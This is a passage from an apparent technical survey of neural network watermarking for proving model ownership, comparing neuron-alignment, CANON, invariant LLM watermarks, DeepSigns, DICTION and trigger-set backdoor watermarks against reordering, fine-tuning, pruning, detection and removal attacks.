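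An earlier defence against reordering, described by Li, Wang and Zhu (2021) in *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment*, identifies each neuron in the marked layer by its responses to 160 secret inputs instead of by its weights. These responses form a code that moves with the neuron. For each input, the owner decides which neurons should respond with about 0 and which with about 2.5, then adjusts the input until they do, leaving the network unchanged. To restore the order in a suspect model, the owner feeds in the 160 inputs, converts each neuron's responses to a string of zeros and ones, and looks up the closest code.

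On a layer with 128 neurons, these specially made inputs correctly identified about 98% of the neurons after a random shuffle. Ordinary training images identified 1%, roughly what guessing would give. It isn't obvious why the training images did so badly, since shuffling alone doesn't change how a neuron responds to them.

In ResNet-18, reordering reduced the verification success rate of four watermarks to 0%, and alignment restored it to between 95% and 99%. With inputs that the owner had prepared for further changes to the network, verification succeeded in 75% to 90% of cases when the attacker also fine-tuned the network, and in 74% to 84% when the attacker pruned it instead.

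The codes can be guaranteed to identify neurons uniquely only when at most 40 of the 160 responses, or 25%, have flipped, because no set of 64 codes of this length can have every pair differ in more than 81 places. Li and colleagues calculate that the codes still work at 40%, but their formula gives an upper limit on what any code could achieve. Random flips are easier to correct than the worst case, which may be why the method worked as well as it did after fine-tuning.

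Rescaling is also a problem because it changes the size of the responses that make up the code. The paper suggests normalising the weights first or using fewer response levels. The experiments already used two levels, the minimum needed to carry information, so normalising is the only one of these options left. The tests did not include rescaling or redundant neurons.

### Comparing the suspect with the owner's copy

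De Sousa Trias and colleagues object that this method requires too much secret material. By their count, the 160 inputs contain 163,840 numbers, while the layer those inputs protect has 73,728 weights. They also note that a reading succeeds if fewer than 40% of its bits are wrong, which in effect reduces a long message to a single bit.

Their own solution needs only an unattacked copy of the marked model. For each neuron in that copy, the owner looks for the neuron in the suspect model whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of weights that are positive multiples of each other and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so rescaling a single neuron doesn't affect the comparison. The owner has to restore one layer at a time because reordering the previous layer does affect it.

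The method was tested on three watermarks in four networks, including one that labels the parts of street scenes and one that compresses video. It restored the watermark after reordering, both alone and combined with random noise, pruning, fine-tuning or lower numerical precision. Fine-tuning matters most, because a careful thief would probably do some. A neuron's incoming weights usually keep roughly the same direction during moderate fine-tuning, but a code made of individual responses can lose many of its digits.

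Letting the owner reorder the suspect model's neurons creates a risk of false claims. A layer of 64 neurons has about 2²⁹⁶ possible orders, more than the 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit messages, so many innocent models probably have some order that yields the owner's message, though finding it could be hard. Choosing the order by comparing weights, without looking at the message, removes most of this freedom. But it still selects the order in which an innocent model most resembles the marked one, which could push some bits towards the owner's message. The coin-toss calculation doesn't account for this effect. To measure it, an owner would have to align many unmarked models in the same way and count how often they pass. The tests by de Sousa Trias and colleagues covered only marked models.

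### How CANON finds redundant neurons

CANON, which Jiang and colleagues published in March 2026, handles redundant neurons as well as reordering. For the outputs to stay the same, the redundant neurons in these attacks must be silent, respond in proportion to another neuron, or cancel each other out. CANON relies on these patterns, which are visible in the neurons' responses even if the weights look ordinary.

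The program runs a fixed set of probe inputs through the suspect model. The probes can be synthetic, so the verifier doesn't need the training data. For each channel (the output of one convolutional filter), the program records whether the channel was active on each probe and how strongly. It then groups channels that were active on exactly the same probes and checks whether the strengths within each group keep a constant ratio from probe to probe.

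CANON then multiplies each channel's outgoing weights by that ratio and adds the results. In the example, the two halves of neuron A respond with 5 and 10, and the ratio is 2 on every probe that activates them. The combined outgoing weight is 1 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 3, which is A's original weight, so CANON merges the halves into one neuron. For the pair with outgoing weights of 4 and −4, the total is zero, so CANON deletes both.

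That would be enough for a simple chain of layers, but modern image networks have branches. ResNet adds the output of one layer to that of a later one, channel by channel, so both need the same layout. DenseNet places the outputs of many layers side by side and passes them to several others. CANON deletes a group only if it cancels out in every layer that receives it, and after each change it rewrites all the receiving layers to match. Jiang and colleagues argue that a thief has to respect the same constraints, because a rewrite that ignored a branch would change the model's outputs.

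CANON detects only channels that are proportional to each other. Larger groups of channels could in principle cancel out in more complicated combinations, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

### What the 100% recovery rate measures

Jiang and colleagues tested nine watermarks, again from all three families, in four convolutional architectures: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet. The task was to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. Their attack added 20% more channels to each layer in one of five ways, then reordered channels and rescaled some by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4.

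That gives 180 combinations of watermark, network and attack. Under attack, between 37.5% and 63.3% of the bits matched. Recovery restored the match to exactly its pre-attack level in all 180 cases, and accuracy never changed. The results were the same with 50% more channels, and also in ResNet-18 on the harder CIFAR-100 photographs, even when the attack doubled the number of channels. Recovery usually took around ten seconds and seldom more than a minute.

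MNIST is a very easy task, but that matters less here than it would for fine-tuning or pruning, because a rewrite preserves the outputs whatever the network has learned. Jiang and colleagues' definition of success is a more important qualification. After CANON has removed the redundant channels, they match the remaining ones to those in a copy of the marked model from before the attack. They count the recovery as successful if every channel has a partner with nearly identical weights, after allowing for differences in order and scale.

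They also report that without that last step, between 33% and 61% of the bits matched for eight of the nine watermarks, which is no better than under attack. Jiang and colleagues write that CANON doesn't require the original model. That holds for removing redundant channels, but in these tests the owner could read most of the watermarks only after matching the channels to a clean copy.

A further experiment confirms that order and scale are the main obstacle. When the attack on ResNet-18 only added silent or cancelling channels, with no deliberate reordering or rescaling, five of the nine watermarks were fully readable without a clean copy. Splitting still defeated eight of the nine, with matches between 55% and 63%.

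The ninth watermark, RIGA, matched on 90% to 99% of its bits without a clean copy, even though its channels were still out of order. Like RIGA's survival under extreme pruning, this result raises the question of whether the reader would also find the message in a model that never carried it. Jiang and colleagues checked that CANON makes no unnecessary changes, and it left the structure of all 36 unattacked models intact. But those models were all watermarked, so the check can't show whether RIGA's reader, or any of the others, would falsely detect a watermark in an unmarked model.

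An owner will normally have kept a clean copy of the model, so needing one is only a small burden, but it does reduce what the watermark contributes. In the tests on ResNet-18, the recovered weights matched the clean copy with an error that rounded to zero at four decimal places. No independently trained network would match tens of thousands of weights that closely, so the match itself is overwhelming evidence of copying. To show who had the model first, the owner then needs little more than a timestamp on the clean copy.

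The watermark would matter more if the thief had also changed the weights enough to make the match doubtful, but Jiang and colleagues did not test that case. CANON may be fragile there because it groups channels only if they were active on exactly the same probes. Even a little fine-tuning could separate a channel from its duplicate by changing its state on one probe. Looser grouping would tolerate such changes but might merge channels that the network needs. The matching method by de Sousa Trias and colleagues survived fine-tuning, but they tested it only on networks without redundant neurons.

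### What carries over to transformers

Language models are transformers, which, unlike convolutional networks, contain attention layers and use LayerNorm. Attention layers let the model combine information from different words. LayerNorm rescales each activation according to the average and spread of all the activations in the layer. CANON doesn't carry changes of layout across either one. Since nearly every transformer block has an attention layer and some form of LayerNorm, CANON could work only on the parts of the network between them.

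The most promising such stretch is the feed-forward part of each block, where a large set of hidden neurons sits between two layers of weights. A thief can reorder these neurons exactly as in the two-neuron example, and CANON's method should apply to them, but Jiang and colleagues did not try it on any transformer. LayerNorm also restricts the thief, because adding neurons before it would generally change the average and spread it uses to normalize, which would change every activation in the layer.

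Attention layers give the thief more freedom. An attention layer scores how relevant one word is to another using two tables of weights, Q and K, and in its basic form the score depends only on their product, QKᵀ. If Q and K were single numbers, 2 and 3, the thief could replace them with 10 and 0.6, and the product would still be 6. Since they are tables, the thief can multiply one by any invertible matrix and adjust the other to keep the product the same. This mixes the weights of different neurons, so a neuron in the rewritten model may have no single counterpart in the original, in which case methods that pair neurons one by one won't work.

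One response, which Yan and colleagues had urged, is to read the watermark from features that stay the same under reordering, rescaling and sign changes. Li and colleagues considered this difficult because ignoring order discards information, and because the approach would not work with existing watermarks.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) follows this approach, with QKᵀ as the unchanging quantity from which the owner computes a matrix A. The watermark is in the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each token. The owner picks 50 places in this table and slightly changes some of the numbers there, solving linear equations so that A · Mᵀ = 0, where M contains the marked rows with their entries reordered. The reorderings are secret and serve as the key. To check a suspect model, the owner recomputes A and tests whether the true key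 brings the product closer to zero than random keys do.

This takes no retraining and hardly affects quality. Llama3-8B averaged 65.6 on ten language tests both with and without the mark. After fine-tuning, most marked places still ranked in the top 20% against random keys. If 80% of them do, and the owner requires 30 of 50 to pass, the check succeeds 99.96% of the time. With 100,000 users, each with a different key, the chance that it identifies any wrong user is 0.007%. Gemma-2B, a smaller model, kept only about 70% of its places in the top 20%. With a threshold of 28, its check succeeds 98.77% of the time, and the chance of identifying a wrong user is 0.2%.

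A stays the same when a thief rewrites the attention layers, but M can change. It comes straight from the embedding table, and a thief can reorder that table's columns by changing the rest of the model to match. The owner therefore has to restore the column order first, using cosine similarity to compare the columns with those of the original table, so this design also needs the original weights. The paper lists reordering, rescaling and invertible matrices among the attacks it withstands, but the experiments in its main text cover pruning, lower precision, fine-tuning and collusion between users.

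Some transformers allow a rewrite that this comparison could not undo. Llama models use a simpler form of LayerNorm that rescales activations using only their overall size. A rotation preserves that size, so a thief could use one to mix the embedding columns instead of reordering them, and no column would have a counterpart in the original. The owner could probably still recover the layout by calculating the rotation from the original embedding table. Llama3-8B's table has about 128,000 rows and only 4,096 columns, which gives far more equations than the calculation needs. The same reasoning applies to matrices that a thief might insert between Q and K. Calculating these transformations would extend matching from single neurons to whole layers, but none of these studies tested it on a model that was both rotated and fine-tuned.

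## DeepSigns and DICTION: reading the watermark from activations

A static watermark stores a message in weights that the owner chooses. DeepSigns and DICTION instead store the message in the activations that the model produces on chosen inputs, and training determines which weights change. This usually leaves a weaker trace in the weights, though not always a negligible one. *DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) introduced the first watermark of this kind. Bellafqira and Coatrieux designed DICTION to carry longer messages and withstand stronger attacks.

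### How DeepSigns shifts the average of a class

In the later layers of an image classifier, images of the same class usually produce similar activations. In a classifier of handwritten digits, for example, the activations for zeros form one cluster and those for sevens form another. DeepSigns models each cluster as a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the class's average activations. The owner secretly chooses a few classes to carry the message and a trigger set of training images from those classes. The trigger set is about 1% of the training data. The owner also generates a random matrix A, with one row for each neuron in the layer and one column for each bit.

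To read the message, the owner runs the trigger images through the model, averages the activations for each marked class and multiplies the averages by A. The sign of each resulting number gives one bit. The 2017 scheme uses the same kind of reader on averaged weights.

Suppose the layer has two neurons, and three trigger images of the digit zero produce the activations (2, 1), (3, 0) and (1, 2). The average is (2, 1). If the column of A for one bit is (1, −1), the weighted sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the bit is 1. An owner who wants the bit to be 0 has to move the average, for instance to (1.4, 1.6), which makes the sum −0.2 and the bit 0.

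The owner does this by fine-tuning a trained model on the loss

E₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂,

where E₀ is the ordinary loss and both coefficients are 0.01. The first new term is

L₁ = Σ ‖μᵢ − fᵢ(x)‖² − Σ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖².

Here fᵢ(x) stands for the activations on an image x from a marked class i, μᵢ for the centre of that class and μⱼ for the centre of an unmarked class. The first sum pulls the activations of a marked class towards their centre, which makes their average more stable. The second sum has a minus sign, so it pushes marked centres away from unmarked ones and keeps the classes easy to tell apart.

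The other new term embeds the message. It is the cross-entropy from the 2017 scheme, summed over every bit b of every marked class:

L₂ = −Σ [b ln y + (1 − b) ln(1 − y)], with y = σ(μᵢ · Aⱼ),

where Aⱼ is the column of A for that bit.

### Why the weights show less

Darvish Rouhani and colleagues rely on a large network having many different settings of its weights with nearly the same accuracy. DeepSigns restricts only the average activations of a few classes on secret inputs, and many of those settings satisfy the restriction. No particular set of weights encodes the message, so a thief can't look for one.

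The size of the changes also matters. One digit classifier in the DICTION experiments has a layer of 512 neurons with 512 inputs each, and its unmarked weights have a standard deviation of 0.04. The 2017 scheme averages these weights over the neurons, which leaves 512 numbers. If each of 256 bits needs a sum of about 7, as in the original experiment, a typical average must change by roughly 7 · √256/512, or 0.22. The weights behind that average must then change by the same amount on average, which is several times their usual size.

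A much smaller change in the weights is enough to move an activation, because each activation is a sum of 512 products of a weight and an input. If the inputs are all about 1, adding 0.002 to each weight, a twentieth of the weights' standard deviation, raises the activation by about 1.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux measured the standard deviation of the weights in the marked layer of four image classifiers, each with a 256-bit message.

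| Model | Unmarked | DICTION | DeepSigns | 2017 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| LeNet, digits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

In the first and third models, the 2017 scheme changes the weights much more than the two activation watermarks do. The rough estimate of 0.22 for the first model is not far from the measured 0.28. Bellafqira and Coatrieux conclude that DICTION disturbs the weights least in all four models, but DeepSigns is closer to the unmarked value in the second. The changes are not always tiny. In ResNet-18, an increase from 0.09 to 0.11 raises the variance by about half, far more than the 2.3% that the forensic watermark for language models adds to its marked weights.

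The changes also follow a pattern. With one marked class, the embedding term pushes each weight in proportion to both how far the neuron's activation has to move and the average size of that weight's input on the trigger images. Suppose the average inputs are (1, 0, 2), and the message requires one neuron's activation to rise and another's to fall. The first neuron's weights might then change by (0.3, 0, 0.6) and the second's by (−0.1, 0, −0.2), both multiples of (1, 0, 2). A histogram hides this pattern because it mixes all the weights, but a classifier trained on many marked models might learn it. Wang and Kerschbaum's classifier detected DeepSigns with more than 90% accuracy, so the watermark does leave some detectable trace.

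DeepSigns can leave a clearer trace in the activations than in the weights. In the fully connected network, it moved the layer's average activation from 1.42 to −0.01 and cut the standard deviation from 0.81 to 0.38. DICTION left both almost unchanged, at 1.42 and 0.82. A thief with only the marked model would find either set of figures hard to interpret, because activations also vary between separately trained models.

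### DICTION's noise images and trained reader

DeepSigns uses ordinary training images as triggers, which Bellafqira and Coatrieux consider a serious weakness. These images make up about 1% of the training data, and the watermark depends on their activations differing from those of similar images in the other 99%. When a thief fine-tunes the model without the watermark's loss terms, the trigger images' activations can drift back towards those of the rest of their class, and the message fades.

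DICTION's triggers are images of noise, with each pixel drawn at random from a normal distribution. They look nothing like the images the model classifies, so the owner can change the model's response to them with little effect on accuracy.

In their survey, Li and colleagues expected that fine-tuning might easily remove a watermark whose triggers are unrelated to the model's task, because the model can learn separate features for the watermark. Triggers from the task's own data make the model use the same features for both, so the watermark is hard to separate from the task. DICTION, which uses noise images as triggers, survived fine-tuning better than DeepSigns, which counts against this expectation. But DICTION also has a different reader, so the comparison doesn't show how much the noise images contributed.

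The owner starts with a trained, unmarked model, keeps one copy of it frozen and trains another copy to carry the mark. In each round, the training program feeds the same noise images x to both. It collects the activations f(x) from a chosen layer of the frozen copy and f′(x) from the same layer of the marked one. A small projection network P, with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, learns to turn f′(x) into the owner's message m and f(x) into a random message r. Its loss is

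d(P(f′(x)), m) + d(P(f(x)), r),

where d is the cross-entropy if the message consists of bits. As in RIGA, the second term stops the network from giving m for every input. Meanwhile, the program trains the marked model to lower

E₀ + λ · d(P(f′(x)), m),

with λ set to 1.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux compare this to a GAN, the pair of competing networks behind RIGA. In their comparison, the layers of the marked model up to the chosen one are the generator, the noise images are its random input, and the projection network is the discriminator. The analogy is loose because DICTION's two networks cooperate instead of competing. Both are trained to lower the same term, d(P(f′(x)), m), and lowering it makes the marked model easier to tell from the unmarked one. RIGA's loss penalises weights that look marked, but DICTION's loss has no such penalty, so any secrecy comes from how little the weights need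 to change.

To read the watermark, the owner generates new noise images, runs them through the suspect model, averages the projection network's outputs for each bit and rounds each average to 0 or 1. The owner can generate as many images as needed and has to store only the mean and standard deviation of the noise. In the tests the mean was 0 and the standard deviation was 1, which an attacker could easily guess, so the watermark's security depended mainly on the projection network.

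### How DeepSigns does with longer messages

In their own tests, Darvish Rouhani and colleagues read every bit correctly after up to 200 passes of fine-tuning and after overwriting. But two of the three test models carried only 4-bit messages, which a random key matches one time in 16. The third, a larger network, WideResNet, carried 128 bits and gives much better evidence. The researchers reported a maximum message length of 64 bits for the digit classifier and 128 for the other two models.

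Their results on pruning are less clear. They report that the mark in WideResNet survived the removal of 80% of the weights, compared with 65% for the 2017 scheme. But *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques*, by a team that included all three of them, tested both schemes with 128 bits in the same layer of the same network and found the 2017 weight watermark slightly more robust.

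Bellafqira and Coatrieux compared DeepSigns with DICTION, using 256-bit messages in the second-to-last layer of the four models above. In the fine-tuning attack, the learning rate was ten times the last one in the original training and fell back after 20 passes. In the overwriting attack, the attacker knew the marked layer and the training data and embedded a second message of 256 or 512 bits. DICTION had no wrong bits after any of these attacks. The table shows both schemes' accuracy before the attacks and the share of DeepSigns' bits that were wrong afterwards. The fine-tuning results are for 100 passes.

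| Model | Accuracy: unmarked | DICTION | DeepSigns | DeepSigns errors: fine-tuning | 256-bit overwriting | 512-bit overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 98.06% | 98.06% | 97.73% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 27.7% |
| Small convolutional | 87.17% | 85.65% | 85.18% | 2.3% | 36.7% | 41.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.70% | 91.58% | 91.36% | 16.4% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| LeNet | 99.16% | 99.10% | 98.75% | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% |

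DICTION kept more of the model's accuracy than DeepSigns in every case. The article's summary says that accuracy with DICTION stays within 0.5% of the unmarked model's, but the small convolutional network lost 1.5 percentage points.

DICTION also withstood the removal of 90% to 95% of the weights, while DeepSigns was more vulnerable. In further tests on ResNet-18, Bellafqira and Coatrieux put the mark in two convolutional layers and in a mixture of all layers, and tried a deeper projection network. Each version survived fine-tuning, overwriting and 80% pruning without an error.

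DeepSigns did worst on LeNet, probably because the marked layer has only 64 activations and each of the two marked classes had to carry 128 bits. With a random matrix, the chance that some set of 64 averages gives all 128 signs correctly is exactly one half. Even if such a set exists, it leaves little margin for later changes. With DICTION, the owner can avoid this limit by training the reader to fit the message.

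### How much of the DeepSigns mark is left

An error rate well below 50% can still identify a model. DeepSigns reads the watermark with a random matrix, so the coin-toss calculation applies if the owner committed to the key in advance. In the fully connected network, the 256-bit overwriting attack left about 51 of the 256 bits wrong, and a random key would do as well far less than once in 10²⁰ tries. Even LeNet's 85 wrong bits after fine-tuning would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. Overwriting did more damage to the watermarks in the other models. A random key would match the small convolutional network's 94 errors about once in 70,000 tries and ResNet-18's 100 errors about once in 3,400, while LeNet's watermark was no longer useful for identifying the model.

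Darvish Rouhani and colleagues count a model as identified only if the whole message can be read from at least one layer without error. By that rule, DeepSigns failed in all four models. An owner who set a threshold in advance, as NeuralMark's owner does, could still have identified some of them.

DeepSigns' results also depend heavily on its settings. In an earlier version of the experiments, with λ₁ and λ₂ set to 1 for most models instead of 0.01, Bellafqira and Coatrieux found that 256-bit overwriting corrupted only 9.4% of the bits in ResNet-18, but 42.7% in the fully connected network. They also had to fill gaps in the original description. For example, they read the activations before ReLU, because ReLU outputs are never negative and the message may require negative averages. Better settings might make DeepSigns look stronger than it does in the table.

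### What DICTION's perfect scores leave open

The overwriting test was probably easier on DICTION than on DeepSigns, because the attacker always used the same scheme as the owner. An attacker using DeepSigns reads the new watermark with a fixed random matrix, so only the model can change to fit it. With DICTION, as with RIGA, the attacker's new reader can do much of the adapting instead. Bellafqira and Coatrieux did not test DICTION against a second watermark with a fixed reader, which might have done more damage.

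The same experiments included ResEncrypt, a static watermark that passes averaged weights through a small trained network before reading the bits. It had no wrong bits after fine-tuning or overwriting in the small convolutional network and ResNet-18, two models in which DeepSigns lost bits. In LeNet, however, more than half of ResEncrypt's bits were wrong after fine-tuning. So a watermark isn't harder to remove just because it is read from activations rather than weights. The method used to extract the bits and the size of the marked layer seem to matter at least as much.

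DICTION's false-positive rate is also uncertain. Its projection network is trained to output random bits for only one unmarked model, the frozen original. Bellafqira and Coatrieux argue that this training prevents false alarms, but they report no readings from separately trained models that never carried the mark. Because the projection network is trained, DICTION's owner needs a timestamped commitment as much as RIGA's owner does.

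### The detection test

Bellafqira and Coatrieux ran a property inference attack on DICTION, in which a detector learns to tell marked models from unmarked ones. They trained the detector on 700 LeNet models marked with different keys and 700 unmarked ones, then tested it on another 100 of each. It was right about 60% of the time on the training models and around 50% on the new ones, no better than guessing.

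This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it seems, because the detector reached only 60% accuracy on its own training examples. A network large enough for the task can usually memorise much of a set of 1,400 examples, even if what it learns is useless on new ones, so the low accuracy suggests that this detector was too small or poorly trained. Bellafqira and Coatrieux tested it only on DICTION. Testing it on DeepSigns as well would have shown whether it could find a watermark that another detector had already found.

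It is also unclear whether the detector used the weights. It is described as using the watermarking features, which in DICTION are activations on noise images. If it used only those activations, the test shows that they are hard to classify without the projection network, but not whether a thief could detect DICTION from the weights.

### The cost of reading from the inside

DICTION takes much less compute to embed than RIGA, because the owner needs one unmarked model instead of hundreds. Training ResNet-18 took 49 minutes, and adding the watermark took less than six. But the owner has to run two copies of the model and train the projection network alongside one of them, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model. Bellafqira and Coatrieux leave transformers to future work.

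DICTION also leaves attacks with dummy neurons to future work, and it dismisses shuffling, claiming that it harms the model. Shuffling does so only if the thief fails to move the neurons' outgoing weights to match. DICTION's projection network takes the activations in a fixed order, so the function-preserving rewrites that defeat DeepSigns should defeat it too, unless the owner first restores the layout.

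The owner has to keep the reader secret and, with DeepSigns, the trigger images too. *ZKROWNN* (2023) makes this easier for DeepSigns with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove ownership without revealing these secrets.

The owner also needs access to the suspect model's activations. *ChainMarks* (2025) describes white-box watermarks as having greater capacity but more limited use because they require such access. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues describe an owner who sends the trigger images to a remote service and collects the activations, but an ordinary online service returns only the model's outputs. If a thief keeps the stolen model on a private server and sells access to it, the owner would need the thief's cooperation or a court order to read either watermark.

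## Backdoor watermarks: reading the watermark from outputs

To embed a backdoor watermark, the owner trains the model to give particular wrong answers on a secret set of trigger inputs. If a thief sells access to a stolen copy, any customer can see its outputs, so the owner can check a suspect service by becoming a customer, sending it the trigger inputs, and counting how many of the answers match.

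### A hundred pictures with random labels

Adi and colleagues designed an early backdoor watermark for image classifiers, and later studies have tested it heavily. The owner collects 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the model's task and gives each a random label, such as "automobile". The training program adds two of these pictures to every batch of 100 ordinary images. A large network can memorise 100 arbitrary labels with almost no effect on its performance on its main task.

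The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Triggers matched, unmarked | Triggers matched, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | 0% | 100% |

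The labels have to be wrong or meaningless. If correct labels were allowed, anyone could commit to a hundred ordinary photographs with their true labels and then claim ownership of any accurate classifier. The verification procedure therefore checks that the labels are not the ones a person would give.

### The chance of accidental agreement

With ten classes, an unmarked model gives each trigger some label, and the owner's random label agrees with it one time in ten. The chance of at least k matches out of 100 is

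Σ C(100, i) · (1/10)ⁱ · (9/10)¹⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, with i running from k to 100.

An unmarked model averages 10 matches, with a standard deviation of 3, so the 7 matches in the table are consistent with chance. It reaches 20 matches about once in 500 tries, 30 about once in 40 million, and 50 about six times in 10²⁴. An owner who requires only 30 matches can therefore lose 70% of the watermark and still have a strong case.

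This calculation holds even if the unmarked model puts every abstract picture into the same class, because the owner drew the labels independently of the model. The calculation fails for schemes that give all the triggers one label, because a model that happens to classify noisy pictures as frogs will match every trigger if the owner chose "frog". *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often unmarked CIFAR-10 models matched by accident and set a threshold for each scheme that about 5% of such tests would pass. The threshold was 15% for random labels, almost exactly what the formula predicts, and 49% for a scheme that adds noise to images and gives them all one label.

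The owner also has to choose the triggers before the theft. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, made false triggers for finished models by changing ordinary pictures almost invisibly. Adi's scheme guards against this with a published commitment to every trigger picture and its label.

### Why rewriting the network doesn't help the thief

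As with DeepSigns, training rather than the owner determines which weights carry a backdoor watermark. Unlike DeepSigns, a backdoor watermark doesn't depend on the order of the activations, so a thief can't disrupt it by reordering them.

A rewrite that preserves the network's function also preserves its answers to the triggers, so the owner can still read the watermark without restoring the original layout or keeping a clean copy. In tests by Lukas and colleagues, random reordering removed DeepSigns but none of the backdoor watermarks.

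Fine-tuning does change the outputs, so its effect depends on how firmly the model has learned the triggers. Adi and colleagues allowed the attacker as much data and as many passes as the original training. A watermark included in the training data from the start survived almost intact. One the owner added to a finished model was weaker, and it faded badly when the attacker replaced the last layer with random weights and retrained the whole network. This difference favours the owner in a dispute, because a thief who adds a second trigger set has to add it to a finished model. After further fine-tuning, the model lost much of its accuracy on the thief's triggers but kept its accuracy on the owner's.

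If a thief retrains the model for a new task, it no longer outputs the labels assigned to the triggers. Adi's team retrained a model from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, then put the original last layer back to test for the watermark. The model still matched 24 of the 100 triggers, whereas chance would produce about one match in ten such tests. That is overwhelming evidence, but replacing a layer requires access to the model's internals, so the owner loses the main advantage of a backdoor watermark, which is being able to check it from outputs alone.

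### What a detector found

*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence against the expectation that backdoor watermarks would be harder to detect than static ones. This had seemed likely because backdoor watermarks impose no pattern on the weights directly, and the paper's own introduction repeats the expectation.

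They trained a small network to tell watermarked classifiers of handwritten digits from unmarked ones, using the same kind of property inference that researchers had used against static watermarks. For each classifier, the detector received the weights and biases of the first layer, plus the average activation of every layer on ordinary images. One test used a watermark that prints the word "TEST" on some images and gives them all the same label. After 50 seconds of training on 294 models, the detector classified all 33 test models correctly. For the noise watermark, it needed 113 models and 3.5 seconds of training to reach perfect accuracy.

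The detector clearly picks up the watermark, although a perfect score on 33 models is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Even the averages of the first-layer weights and offsets differed between marked and unmarked models. This is plausible for a logo or a fixed noise pattern, because the first layer has to recognise it, and the logo images made up about a tenth of the training data. If all the marked models carried the same logo, the detector may have learned to recognise that logo rather than watermarks in general.

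It is unclear how easily an attacker can detect a watermark that uses abstract pictures. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe their attack as effective against all three kinds of trigger, but they report detection results only for the logo and the noise. A hundred unrelated pictures with various labels share no pattern that the first layer could detect, so this watermark is probably harder to find. The attacker also had the training data, knew the embedding method, and could train hundreds of comparable models. RIGA's hiding term made DeepSigns much harder to detect under similar conditions, and an owner could presumably add a similar term to a backdoor watermark.

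### Recognising the owner's questions

A thief who runs the service also sees every query, and a trigger such as a picture of abstract shapes looks odd among photographs of animals and cars. Lee and colleagues tested whether a thief could recognise triggers as they arrived and answer them at random. The thief's filter learned what ordinary images look like and flagged images that looked different. On an equal mix of triggers and ordinary images, where guessing would be right half the time, the filter was at least 85% accurate for 38 of 55 watermarked models.

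For the abstract pictures, accuracy was 99.5% with a digit classifier but 67.5% with CIFAR-10 and 60% with TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The filter had few examples of each TinyImageNet class to learn from. One of the schemes the filter detected least reliably takes its triggers from the same source as the ordinary training images and gives them wrong labels.

This attack doesn't change the stolen model, so making the weights more robust can't prevent it. Testing a live service also reveals the triggers to the thief, who can store them and train the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues suggest embedding several trigger sets and revealing one at a time, but a model can learn only a limited number of triggers before its accuracy drops.

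### The removal studies of 2019 to 2021

Shafieinejad and colleagues also removed the watermarks. Their attacker had the half of the original image collection that the owner hadn't used, without its labels, and labeled it with the stolen model. A new network trained on those labels gave the owner's chosen label to only 8.1% of the logo triggers on CIFAR-10, 3.4% of the noise triggers and 20% of the abstract pictures. Its accuracy was at most 3.7 percentage points lower. They call this full removal, but the abstract pictures still left the owner some evidence, because at least 20 matches out of 100 would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries.

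Training the new network took longer than training the marked one. A faster attack started from the stolen weights and reached the same accuracy in 20 to 33 minutes, compared with the 112 to 178 minutes the owner had needed. Shafieinejad's team argue that their results refute the claim by Adi's team that such watermarks are hard to remove. The slower attack does not strictly refute it, because Adi's definition allows the attacker unrestricted access to correct labels and excludes attacks that take as long as training a fresh model. But the attack does expose a gap in the definition, which assumes easy access to labels even though thieves may steal a model mainly to avoid collecting and labelling data.

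Two larger studies followed in 2021. Lee and colleagues used each of 11 trigger-set watermarking schemes to mark classifiers for five image datasets, which gave 55 marked models. Their attackers had half of the test images and some unrelated images. Some attackers also knew which scheme the owner had used, though not the trigger images, and could make imitation triggers to train against. The team counted an attack as successful only if the model lost no more than five percentage points of accuracy.

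They conclude that an attacker who knows the scheme can break all 11 schemes by copying the model. This is true if the owner has to show that at least 80% of the triggers still match. When the threshold was 10%, the same attack succeeded against only 18 of the 55 models. The abstract pictures still matched 39 times out of 100 on the digits and 27 times on CIFAR-10, so both watermarks count as removed under the 80% rule. But a random trigger set would match at least 39 times less than once in ten trillion tries, and at least 27 times about once in 800,000. An owner who had committed to the triggers beforehand could have identified both copies.

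Lee et al. write that it is hard to say how many matches should count as proof. For random labels, the formula above gives the number. Their study is stronger evidence against the schemes whose watermarks almost disappeared when the model was copied. After copying, the triggers of the output-based version of DeepSigns matched at most 11% of the time on any of the five collections.

Lukas and colleagues made the attacker's task much harder. They tested 11 watermarks, black-box and white-box, against 29 attacks, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The owner could choose the best settings for each watermark, and the attacker could choose the best attack against it. An attack succeeded only if it lowered accuracy by at most five points and pushed the match below the low thresholds described earlier, where the watermark is no longer even weak evidence of ownership.

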